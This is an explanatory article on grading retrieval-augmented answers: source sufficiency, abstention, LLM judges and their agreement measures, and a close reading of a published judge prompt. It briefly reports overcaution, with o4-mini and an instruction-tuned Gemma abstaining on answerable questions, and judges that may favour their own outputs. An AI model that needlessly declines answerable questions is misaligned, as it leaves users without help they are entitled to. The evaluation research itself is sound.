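# Evaluating retrieval-augmented answers: whether the sources contain the answer, whether the response is correct, and what it cites

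## How retrieval-augmented question answering works and what can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software searches a collection of documents and gives a few passages, the sources, to a large language model, which writes the reply. Businesses use it to let people ask questions in ordinary language about a body of text, such as a shop's policies or a hospital's guidelines. Answers can go wrong in more than one way, so a grader has to check separately whether the sources contained the information, whether the response was correct, and which sources support it. Language models now do much of this checking, and they also make mistakes.

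### From question to answer

A language model can answer questions without documents by using what it retains from its training text. This knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is called parametric knowledge or, informally, memory. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that memory stops growing when training ends. Memory also rarely includes a company's private files. Retrieval gives the model access to the newer and private information its memory lacks.

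Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline that resembles those used in industry. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it the same way and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. A second model, the reranker, compares these chunks with the question and reorders them. Only the top few go to the generator, the language model that writes the reply.

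This method is called dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval, which is older, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, usually with the BM25 formula. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with a hybrid that merges the two rankings. The choice can determine whether the system finds the right passage. For example, if a shop's policy only mentions "headphones", a word-matching retriever may find nothing useful for a customer who types "headset".

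*Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), another survey, describes the final step as conditioning on both the question and the documents. A model on its own assigns a probability P(y | x) to each possible answer y given the question x. Given passages d as well, it assigns P(y | x, d). The parameters are the same in both cases, so the passages can change the answer without erasing what the model learned in training. Nothing in the set-up guarantees that the answer will follow the passages when the two conflict.

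Models can answer many questions on some tests from memory. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 48% of a sample of HotpotQA questions without being given any passages. Most HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, though some have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess.

Answering from memory and answering from a document are different skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models of late 2025 on each separately. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on factual questions from memory and 36.2% on long answers that had to stick to a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between one model's scores means little. But o3 did better than Claude on the first test and worse on the second, which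 a difference in difficulty between the tests can't explain. Access to outside material can also outweigh differences in memory. Models that can use tools score almost perfectly on the factual questions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which is why the paper recommends the benchmark only as a test of memory.

### Three passages and four replies

Take an invented case. A customer asks an online shop how long she has to return a headset that she has already opened. The retriever finds three passages:

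- Passage 1 gives 30 days for returning unopened goods.
- Passage 2 gives 14 days for returning opened headphones.
- Passage 3 is about shipping.

The answer is 14 days, if a headset counts as headphones. Suppose the retriever misses passage 2, so the model sees only passages 1 and 3. Passage 1 is still on topic, since it concerns returns and gives a number of days, but it doesn't cover her case. For this reason, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) argue in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that we should measure whether the sources are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough information to answer the question, rather than just whether they are relevant.

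Here are four replies the model might give, with a bracketed number wherever it cites a passage.

| Reply | With passage 2 | Without passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "14 days [2]" | Correct, and the citation backs it | Correct, but it cites a passage the model never received |
| "30 days [1]" | Incorrect: the model had the answer and used the wrong passage | Incorrect: retrieval missed the answer and the model didn't hold back |
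| "14 days", from memory | Correct, and passage 2 happens to agree | Correct but unsupported |
| "The documents do not say" | Needless abstention | Right abstention |

An abstention is a response that declines to answer. It is correct only if the sources given to the model don't contain the answer, but its wording is the same whether or not they do.

Researchers disagree about the third reply. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers correctly whenever the sources combined with its own knowledge are enough, and otherwise abstains. By that standard, answering "14 days" from memory is acceptable. von Däniken and colleagues are stricter: a model that lacks the necessary passages should abstain, and a correct answer from memory counts against it. The stricter rule seems better for a shop's return policy, because an answer from memory may come from another shop's policy.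 It seems harder to justify for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose the shop scores each reply 1 if the customer got the right answer and 0 if she didn't. "30 days [1]" and "The documents do not say" both score 0, whether or not the model was given passage 2. A score of 0 can therefore mean any of four things, including that the model was right to say "The documents do not say" because passage 2 was missing.

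*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines a retrieval failure as a case where no retrieved chunk comes from the document that holds the answer, and a generation failure as one where the evidence is there but the model's answer doesn't match. Retrieval failures call for work on the search index or the retriever, and generation failures for a better prompt or model. The study found that better retrieval did not reliably improve answers, possibly because extra passages also make the relevant evidence harder for the model to find.

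Von Däniken and colleagues found that models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give incorrect answers. On HotpotQA with dense retrieval, two small models, Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, each answered 26.0% of questions correctly. Apertus abstained on 3.8% and answered about 70% incorrectly, while Qwen abstained on 48.9% and answered about 25% incorrectly. Some answers counted as incorrect may have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer. Judging whether Qwen abstained appropriately also requires splitting its abstention rate by whether retrieval found all the needed evidence. Qwen abstained 56.8% of the time when some evidence was missing and 4.4% of the time when none was, so most of its abstentions were appropriate.

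Failures can also begin before retrieval, when documents are split into chunks. Leung and colleagues describe a question about which platform a travel company launched in April 2019. The answer was an online booking platform, but the chunking software had cut off the sentence that named it, and the model replied that the platform was "not specified". That reply was correct given the model's sources, but the system still failed because the original document contained the answer.

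The same team used an automatic classifier to attribute 832 incorrect answers to the stage that caused them: 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. The team then changed how the software split documents and passed more chunks to the generator. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. The whole gain came from the earlier stages, while errors attributed to the generator rose from 272 to 288. These counts are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time and tended to attribute errors to the generator that people attributed to retrieval. But accuracy alone would not have shown that the generator was now the main problem.

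### LLM judges and what they grade against

Sorting answers this way by hand is slow, so researchers can use an LLM judge, or autorater, which is a language model prompted to grade an answer, a citation or a set of sources. It replaces cruder software that checks whether a response contains the exact text of the reference answer, the answer that a dataset treats as right. Joren and colleagues give examples of how that check fails. It rejects "August 13, 1896" where the reference is "13 August 1896", and "Jerry Buss" where the reference is "Gerald Hatten Buss". When asked for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, one model rambled about the forging of the Rings of Power without naming the series as its answer. The software accepted the response because it contained the right words.

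A judge can grade a response against the reference answer without needing the passages. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge the question, the response and the reference answer, and the judge scores 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. Because judges can favour whichever text comes first, the judge scores each response twice, with the response and reference answer swapped, and the two scores are averaged. In the headset case, such a judge passes both versions of "14 days" and fails "30 days [1]".

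A judge can also grade a reply against the sources, without a reference answer. It reads the three passages and decides whether they support the reply. If passage 2 is missing, "14 days" from memory fails this check even though it is correct. A reply can also pass this check and be incorrect. If the shop changed its policy to 21 days last week and nobody updated passage 2, the passage fully supports "14 days [2]", but the answer is wrong. Joren and colleagues found such conflicts, where the answer in the source disagreed with the dataset's reference answer.

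Researchers use the word "hallucinated" in two ways. Joren and colleagues apply it to incorrect answers, meaning those that disagree with the reference answer. Other researchers apply it to answers the sources don't support, even when they are true. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

A judge's grades depend on the material it is given. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges given only a reference answer mark down correct answers that it omits. A judge also may not follow the reference it has. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and asked judges to grade by them. Reliability dropped sharply across many models because the judges relied on their own memory instead. The experiment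 is artificial, but a judge would face much the same conflict when grading answers about a shop with an unusual return policy.

### How to measure a judge

Judges make mistakes, so researchers compare judges' labels with trusted labels, usually from people. Four of the standard measures are based on counts of correct and incorrect labels. If a judge flags bad responses, "positive" means "flagged as bad".

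- Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are bad.
- Recall is the share of bad responses that the judge flags. The true positive rate is the same thing.
- The false positive rate is the share of good responses that the judge flags by mistake.
- The false negative rate is the share of bad responses that it misses, or one minus recall.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A flagged 63 of the 83 and 133 good responses, for a recall of 76%, a precision of 32% and a false positive rate of 14.5%. Judge B flagged 47 of the 83 and 69 good responses, for a recall of 57%, a precision of 41% and a false positive rate of 7.5%. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%. But accuracy is of little use when bad responses are rare, since a judge that never flagged anything would reach 91.7% here.

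Precision also depends on how rare bad responses are. If half of the responses had been bad and judge A had kept the same two error rates, its precision would have been about 84% instead of 32%. The meaning of "false positive" depends on which label a study treats as positive. For a judge of sources, "positive" may well mean "sufficient", and a false positive is then a set of passages that the judge wrongly accepts as sufficient.

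Often there is no settled truth to compare with, only a second rater, and then the natural measure is how often the two agree. Say two raters grade 100 answers. Each calls 90 of them correct, and they agree on 90. If they had handed out labels at random at those same rates, both would say "correct" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "incorrect" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa takes this out:

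κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 is so low because each rater marks 10 answers incorrect, but the two agree on only 5 of them. They also agree that 85 answers are correct, and they disagree on the remaining 10.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a contrasting medical example. Two obstetricians labelled 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agreed on 17, or 85%. Their raw agreement was lower than in the example above, but they used the two labels more evenly, so the agreement expected by chance is only 52% and kappa is 0.69.

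Reports on LLM judges often give only the judges' raw agreement with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports results for 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, because the raw figure also excludes comparisons that people scored as ties.

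Collot and colleagues object that kappa, too, changes with how common each label is, and that it measures a judge's consistency with another rater rather than its accuracy. Where trustworthy labels exist, they prefer to average the judge's recall on bad responses and its recall on good ones. On this measure, judge A scores 0.81 and judge B scores 0.75.

Human annotators don't always agree with each other, so a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them every time. Han and colleagues had three expert annotators compare each of 1,994 answers with reference answers and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement.

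## A published judge prompt, read field by field

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) includes the full prompt that its judge used to grade retrieval-augmented answers. The researchers work at Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service chatbots. They mainly studied whether models follow a business's instructions about tone, format and scope, but they also graded the content of the answers. One short prompt covers the sources, the response and the supporting passages.

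### What the judge sees and decides

The judge receives the customer's question, the search results and the chatbot's answer. It gets no reference answer, so it has to work out the right answer itself. It also doesn't see the business's instructions to the chatbot. It then fills in three fields.

The first field, `is_answer_exist`, is true if the search results contain content that "directly or inferentially answers the question". It is false if they lack the necessary information, are unrelated or are insufficient. The field assesses only the sources, so the chatbot's answer should not affect it. Because inference counts, passage 2 in the headset case should make the field true even though it only mentions headphones. The prompt sets no limit on how loose an inference can be.

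The second field, `response_quality`, takes one of three labels:

- "correct" means that the model answered accurately, using relevant information from the sources and no unsupported inferences.
- "hallucinate" means that the model introduced information the sources don't support, or wrongly treated unrelated content as relevant.
- "abstain" means that the model acknowledged it couldn't answer for lack of information, or held back because relevant knowledge was absent.

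The third field, `answer_ids`, lists the sources "used (or that should have been used)" to support the answer. Those can be two different lists. Suppose the chatbot has all three passages and replies "30 days [1]". It used passage 1 but should have used passage 2, so a judge could reasonably return either one, or both. A shop would need the first list to find out which passages mislead its chatbot, and the second to find out which passage held the answer. The chatbots in the study also had to list the passages they had used, so a judge's list with a single clear meaning would have been a useful check on theirs.

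The prompt has no field for an explanation, although the study's other judge prompt, which looks for broken instructions, requires a reason for every violation. Explanations give a human auditor something to check, and asking for them may also affect the verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict, after it or not at all. Explaining afterwards gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings.

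Some replies fit none of the three labels. Suppose the customer also asks whether she needs her receipt, which no passage mentions. The best reply is "14 days, but the documents do not say whether you need the receipt", which is partly an answer and partly an abstention. The `is_answer_exist` field has the same problem, since the sources cover only half of the question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such partly covered questions and points out that earlier tests, including the one by Joren and colleagues, give each question a single grade. Those tests also label the sources as either sufficient or insufficient, though the paper mentions a 2026 benchmark that uses five levels.

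Clarifying questions don't fit any of the labels either. Tripathi and colleagues wrote instructions for five chatbot personas, such as an IT support agent, and three of the five tell the chatbot to sometimes ask a clarifying question. One of those three tells it to ask whenever it lacks the information to answer. A chatbot that follows this rule hasn't answered or invented anything, and it hasn't quite declined to answer, but the judge still has to give its reply one of the labels.

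### Six combinations

The first two fields have six possible combinations. In the table below, the left column covers the case where the chatbot received all three passages, and the right column covers the case where retrieval missed passage 2.

| `response_quality` | `is_answer_exist` true | `is_answer_exist` false |
|---|---|---|
| correct | "14 days [2]": good behaviour | "14 days", from memory: contradictory |
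| hallucinate | "30 days [1]": failure, the model misused adequate sources | "30 days [1]": failure, the model should have abstained |
| abstain | "The documents do not say": failure, a needless abstention | "The documents do not say": good behaviour |

The top right cell should always be empty, because an answer is only "correct" if it uses relevant information from the sources, and "false" means that the sources don't have enough information. If passage 2 is missing and the response says "14 days" from memory, the judge should label it "hallucinate" under the prompt's definitions. But a judge whose own answer would be 14 days may well label it "correct".

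If a case falls in that cell, at least one of the judge's two labels must be wrong. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of judge errors without any human labelling. If the prompt forbade the combination, the count would be useless, because the judge could change either label to make the pair consistent.

The prompt is also unclear about how to label the needless abstention in the bottom left cell. It counts as "abstain" if "due to lack of information" means the reason the chatbot gave, but it has no label if the phrase means that the information was actually missing.

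The body of the paper makes this harder to settle because it defines two of the labels differently from the prompt. In the body, a model abstains when it "appropriately acknowledges limitations" because it lacks sufficient information. That definition excludes needless abstentions, but the results section criticises one model for abstaining when it could have answered, so the label must have covered those cases in practice. The body also requires a "correct" answer to follow all of the business's instructions, which the judge couldn't have checked because this prompt doesn't include them. If a persona limits replies to four sentences and the chatbot gives the right answer, "14 days", in a six-sentence reply, the answer is correct by the prompt's definition but not by the body's.

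### What the published totals leave out

Tripathi and colleagues took 600 queries from their company's internal benchmark and paired each one with relevant snippets of text and a set of instructions. They tested 13 model configurations, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning as two, though parts of the paper speak of ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. These are some of the results:

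| Model (2025) | Correct | Hallucinate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the models being evaluated, so it graded its own answers. Judges can favour their own writing, a bias the paper mentions in its review of earlier work. Four models scored higher than Claude on correct answers, which rules out strong favouritism but not a slight increase in Claude's score.

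The team chose Claude after comparing several candidate judges with human judgments on part of the data. They report that Claude agreed best with people but give no figure. The strength they describe is also in detecting broken instructions, a different task from distinguishing correct answers from hallucinations and abstentions. The shares in the table therefore have no measured error rate.

The bigger problem is that the table reports only `response_quality`, which merges the six cells into three. o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both abstained on 16% of the questions. Tripathi and colleagues looked into o4-mini and concluded that it tends to "overthink" and abstain on questions it could easily have answered. They don't give a count, and the table can't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same or abstained mostly when the snippets didn't contain enough information to answer.

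Every model answered the same 600 questions from the same snippets, so GPT-5's score limits how many of o4-mini's abstentions could have been justified. GPT-5 answered 88% correctly, and "correct" requires support from the snippets. If the judge's labels are right, the snippets therefore fell short on at most 12% of the questions, or 72. o4-mini abstained on about 96, so at least 24 or so of its abstentions were needless, and all of them could have been if the snippets always contained the answer. For GPT-5, anywhere from none to all of its roughly 54 abstentions could have been needless.

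The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash show why this matters for choosing a model. With reasoning on, hallucinations fell by five points, abstentions rose by four and correct answers rose by one. (The paper's text gives the fall in hallucinations as one point, but the shares in the table only add up to 100% with a fall of five.) If the extra abstentions came on questions that the snippets couldn't answer, reasoning was a clear improvement. If the snippets did contain the answers, the model mostly replaced hallucinations with unnecessary abstentions. A shop might still prefer that, because a customer told "The documents do not say" can ask a member of staff, while one wrongly told "30 days" may miss the deadline.

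The judge had already filled in `is_answer_exist` for every answer, so publishing all six counts would have required no further grading. Readers could then have added the two good cells to get the models' policy adherence, which is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly when the sources suffice and abstains when they don't.

Other scoring schemes treat abstentions worse. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a comparison of ways to build RAG systems for scientific questions, the judge sees only the question and the answer. If it first decides that the answer isn't a genuine attempt, every score is 0. Otherwise, it rates accuracy, completeness and other qualities from 1 to 5. A chatbot that correctly says its documents don't contain the answer therefore scores 0, while one that makes something up scores at least 1. The judge also rates "faithfulness"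 without seeing the sources, so it can only guess from the wording whether they support a claim.

### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

In Tripathi and colleagues' prompt, "hallucinate" means unsupported by the sources. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, grade against a reference answer instead. Their judge checks whether the response means the same as any of the accepted answers and labels it correct, incorrect or abstain. (Other graders call the third label "not attempted".) The two prompts would give opposite verdicts on two of the headset replies discussed earlier:

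| Reply | Graded against the sources | Graded against a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| True but unsupported: "14 days" from memory, with passage 2 missing | hallucinate | correct |
| Supported by a source that is itself wrong: "14 days [2]", after the shop has changed its policy to 21 days | correct | incorrect |

In the second case, Tripathi and colleagues' prompt does require an accurate answer, but the judge can check accuracy only against the sources and its own memory.

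The difference can reverse a comparison between models. Yeh and Li gave Gemma3-27B trivia questions that it could answer without help, together with one random document. The base version, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, answered 89.4% correctly. The instruction-tuned version answered 1.7% correctly and abstained on 97.6%. The base version is far better when measured against reference answers, and Yeh and Li regard the tuned version's abstentions as a loss of usefulness. Under Tripathi and colleagues' definitions, the base version hallucinated on nearly every question, because a random document can't support its answers, while the tuned version was almost always right to abstain.

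One solution is to ask both questions, as Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) do in *Know Or Not*, which tests whether chatbots abstain when their knowledge base lacks the answer. They turn documents into separate facts, write a question about each one, and remove that fact before asking the question. One judge prompt checks whether the model abstained. If it didn't, a second prompt compares its answer with the expected one. In one example, they ask which Apollo mission lasted longest and give the model facts about other missions and spacecraft. The model correctly answers "Apollo 17" from memory.

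Foo and colleagues still count this as a failure to abstain, because nobody knows in advance where a model's memory stops being reliable. But their method separates true unsupported answers from false ones, while Tripathi and colleagues' prompt labels both "hallucinate". When the answers are about a shop's return policy, the false ones are clearly more urgent.

The drawback is that a reference answer has to exist. Foo and colleagues get theirs from the facts they remove. When a customer types a new question into a live chatbot, there is usually no reference answer, so a judge can only grade the reply against the sources.

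### One call or several

Tripathi and colleagues' judge fills in all three fields in one call that includes the chatbot's answer. This saves money, but the answer may affect how the judge reads the sources. If the chatbot said "The documents do not say", the judge may search less carefully for passage 2 and mark `is_answer_exist` false, which would count a needless abstention as a justified one. If passage 2 is missing and the chatbot confidently replies "30 days [1]", the judge may accept passage 1 as sufficient and the reply as correct. Both mistakes count a failure as a good outcome, which makes the chatbot look better than it is.

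The study's data could show how often this happens. Thirteen configurations answered each question from the same snippets, so the judge decided 13 times whether those snippets contained the answer, and its decisions should agree. If it chose "false" more often when the chatbot had abstained, the chatbot's responses were probably influencing its decisions. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

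The alternative is to judge the sources in a separate call that leaves out the chatbot's answer. Von Däniken and colleagues use two prompts. Their retrieval judge receives only the question and the documents, and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether the documents are sufficient. Their task judge also receives the answer, and checks whether it covers every part of the question and contains only correct information from the documents. It also replies only "Yes" or "No", so it has no separate label for an abstention.

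Other teams judge one passage at a time and show the judge the reference answer. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as relevant only if it contains the information needed to answer the question. This works when a single passage holds the whole answer, but not when the answer is split across passages. For example, if one passage gives 14 days for opened audio equipment and another lists headsets as audio equipment, neither answers the customer's question alone, though together they do. Yeh and Li's prompt handles this better because it counts a passage as relevant if it supplies a necessary step. That still doesn't show whether all the steps are present, so checking whether the sources suffice requires judging them as a set.

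There is some evidence that scoring several things together changes the scores. Human raters who like one aspect of a piece of work tend to rate its other aspects higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes something like this in LLM judges, which gave similar scores on different criteria even when the work was objectively weaker on some. Judging each criterion separately eased the problem but cost more.

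Zhang and colleagues tested the effect directly on medical and scientific answers. Their judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, either one criterion per call or all at once. Judging all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. The larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models rather than with human opinion.

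Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels instead. They had judges check long research reports and records of coding work against specific requirements, and found that putting several requirements in one call saved effort but reduced accuracy.

Newer judges are more reliable on average, but their individual verdicts still change. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive 2026 models make about 5,000 judgments twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in a single call.

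| Judge | Verdicts that changed between the two methods | Verdicts that changed when identical requests were rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |

Ordinary randomness therefore explains only some of the change. The reruns covered only about a tenth of the material, and the two methods ran eight days apart, so model updates may also have contributed. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points for any judge. It changed more on individual tasks, and in both directions. Luna gained 5.9 points on learners' essays and lost 5.3 on long answers to everyday questions.

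A stable average is more reassuring for ranking models than for filling in the six-cell table, which depends on two verdicts about the same case. If a judge wrongly marks `is_answer_exist` false for one abstention and true for another, the totals stay the same, but both cases end up in the wrong cell.

A judge's first decision may also influence its second. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing a judge an earlier score made its own score less independent, even though the earlier scores were random. When a single call produces both decisions, a judge that has written "true" for `is_answer_exist` has that value in its context when it grades the response. The experiment differed in presenting the earlier scores as someone else's, but the risk seems similar.

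None of these experiments tested a prompt that asks about the sources and the answer together, so the size of the effect in Tripathi and colleagues' study is unknown. Showing the judge the answer may also help, since a judge that has overlooked passage 2 in a long list could find it when the chatbot's reply cites it. Separate calls also cost more. Rao and Callison-Burch's one-criterion method needed almost five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini.

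It seems worth making one extra call to judge the sources without the answer. The other two fields can share a call, since both require the judge to compare the answer with the sources. Separate calls also make the contradictory cell more informative, because a judge that fills in both fields at once can adjust one to fit the other and hide a disagreement that separate calls would reveal.

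## Tests of whether a judge can tell that the sources suffice

Judging the sources in a separate call helps only if the judge is right about whether they suffice. To test that, researchers need a definition of "sufficient" that people can apply by hand. They also need trusted labels to compare with the judge's, and those labels have proved harder to get than the definition.

### What counts as sufficient

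Joren and colleagues define a set of sources as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that it could be an answer at all, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a location. Sources don't suffice if their information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialised knowledge that they lack.

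The sources can suffice even when they lead to a wrong answer, such as when the shop has changed its policy to 21 days but passage 2 still gives 14.

Sufficiency differs from entailment, which starts from a known answer. In an entailment test, the grader takes an answer A and checks whether the sources support the statement "the answer to the question is A". If they do, they also suffice, because A is a plausible answer. But sources can suffice without supporting A. When the reference answer is 21 days, the outdated passage 2 fails the entailment test and passes the sufficiency test. The same happens when the reference answer concerns one person and the source describes another with the same name. Joren and colleagues count sources as sufficient even if the answer they support is wrong, because a live system has no reference answer to check against and because the reference answers in datasets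 are sometimes wrong.

When a question needs several facts, a reader is allowed to combine facts from the sources but not to supply a missing link between them. For example, the sources show that Bob was born in New York if they say that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there. Saying only that his mother was born in New York isn't enough.

Questions can also be ambiguous. Suppose someone asks "What sport does Mia play?" and the sources describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call these sources sufficient because they contain the answer whichever Mia the question means. Ambiguous sources are insufficient unless they also contain enough to resolve the ambiguity. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the sources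 add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, they suffice, because no train runs from Texas to France.

The train example doesn't fit well with the rule about missing links, because the reader has to know where Marseille is and that isn't in the sources. People will disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow. In the headset case, a strict judge could reject passage 2 because it doesn't specify that a headset counts as headphones.

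### The first judge and its 115 test items

Joren and colleagues turned this definition into a judge prompt. The judge receives the question, the sources and a date to treat as the time of asking, since some answers change over time. It lists the smaller questions it must settle, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic. Then it answers them, writes an explanation and gives a 1 for sufficient or a 0 for insufficient.

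The prompt includes one worked example, which asks what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The sources name the publisher as the British Railways Board and say it operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1. They also say it ran most British rail services until 1997, a date a careless reader might pick instead. The retrieval judge that von Däniken and colleagues use has a much shorter prompt, with no worked example and an instruction not to explain the verdict.

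To validate their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024), Joren and colleagues labelled 115 items by hand without looking at the reference answers. They deliberately made the items hard, often including passages that mention the right person or place but don't answer the question. They compared the judge with FLAMe, a smaller model trained for grading, and with two methods that need the reference answer: an entailment model and a simple search for the answer's text. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

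| Method | Accuracy | Sufficient sources rejected (of 62) | Insufficient sources accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 8 | 7 |
| FLAMe | 87.8% | 4 | 10 |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer's text | 80.9% | 15 | 7 |

As expected from the definitions, the entailment model rarely accepts insufficient sources but rejects many sufficient ones. Its accuracy on new items is probably a little lower than 83%, since the researchers chose its cut-off score using these same 115 items.

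With only 115 items, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96% from sampling error alone. The items also came from PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, while the team then used the judge on FreshQA, HotpotQA and Musique. Musique questions take two to four steps to answer. The judge called 55.4% of Musique's source sets insufficient, although the dataset's builders had assembled them to contain the answers, a result Joren and colleagues call "perhaps surprising". Either the builders made many mistakes or the judge misses answers that take several steps, and the 115 items can't show which.

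Another weakness of FLAMe is that it can read only short texts, so the team cut the sources into chunks and accepted a set if any one chunk was sufficient. Like judging one passage at a time, this misses answers that combine facts from different places. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on answering questions from stored memories, compares the problem to a trial, where a court can rule on the relevance of each exhibit separately but has to weigh all the evidence together. The published FLAMe prompt also swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone reusing it would need to check the wording.

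### Newer and larger tests

Researchers have since compared other sufficiency judges with people, though not always on question answering. *SkillPager* (2026) describes software that selects the useful parts of long instruction documents for AI agents. Its judge decides whether the selected parts contain every step the agent needs. On 96 cases, the judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time (kappa 0.65). Each verdict was the majority of three votes, and agreement was higher on unanimous votes (85%) than on split ones (79%). The researchers deliberately made split votes half of the sample, so agreement on ordinary cases may be somewhat higher.

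People disagree about sufficiency too. For *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of online rumours, two reviewers independently decided whether each of 600 packets of evidence was sufficient to judge a claim. They agreed on 82%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a judge that matches one person 82% of the time may be doing about as well as a second person.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) reports a much larger test of question answering. The researchers ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on 74,841 cases from six datasets, using GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. The labels for whether the sources sufficed come from how the datasets were built, not from someone reading every case.

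In one example, someone asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. Replacing the second passage with one about the film's awards makes the sources insufficient while keeping them on topic. Other cases are made by deleting a needed passage, or by keeping the passages and changing the question to a related one that they don't answer.

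The researchers then paired sufficient and insufficient cases and measured how often the judge rated the sufficient one higher, with ties counting half. For a judge that only outputs yes or no, this measure equals the average of its recall on sufficient sources and its recall on insufficient ones. Luna scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance. By the same measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.93 on the 115 items.

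Luna is probably not the worse judge, since the two tests differ so much. Its lowest score, 0.676, was on NeoQA, which uses invented news stories and supplies up to 120 articles per question. Chen and colleagues also cut each passage to 1,600 characters before giving it to Luna, which may have removed some of the evidence. Still, 93% seems too high an estimate of how well the prompt works in general.

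Model size made a large difference. With the same prompt, the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.540. Using a shorter prompt and taking the probability the model gave to "yes" as its rating raised the score to 0.664.

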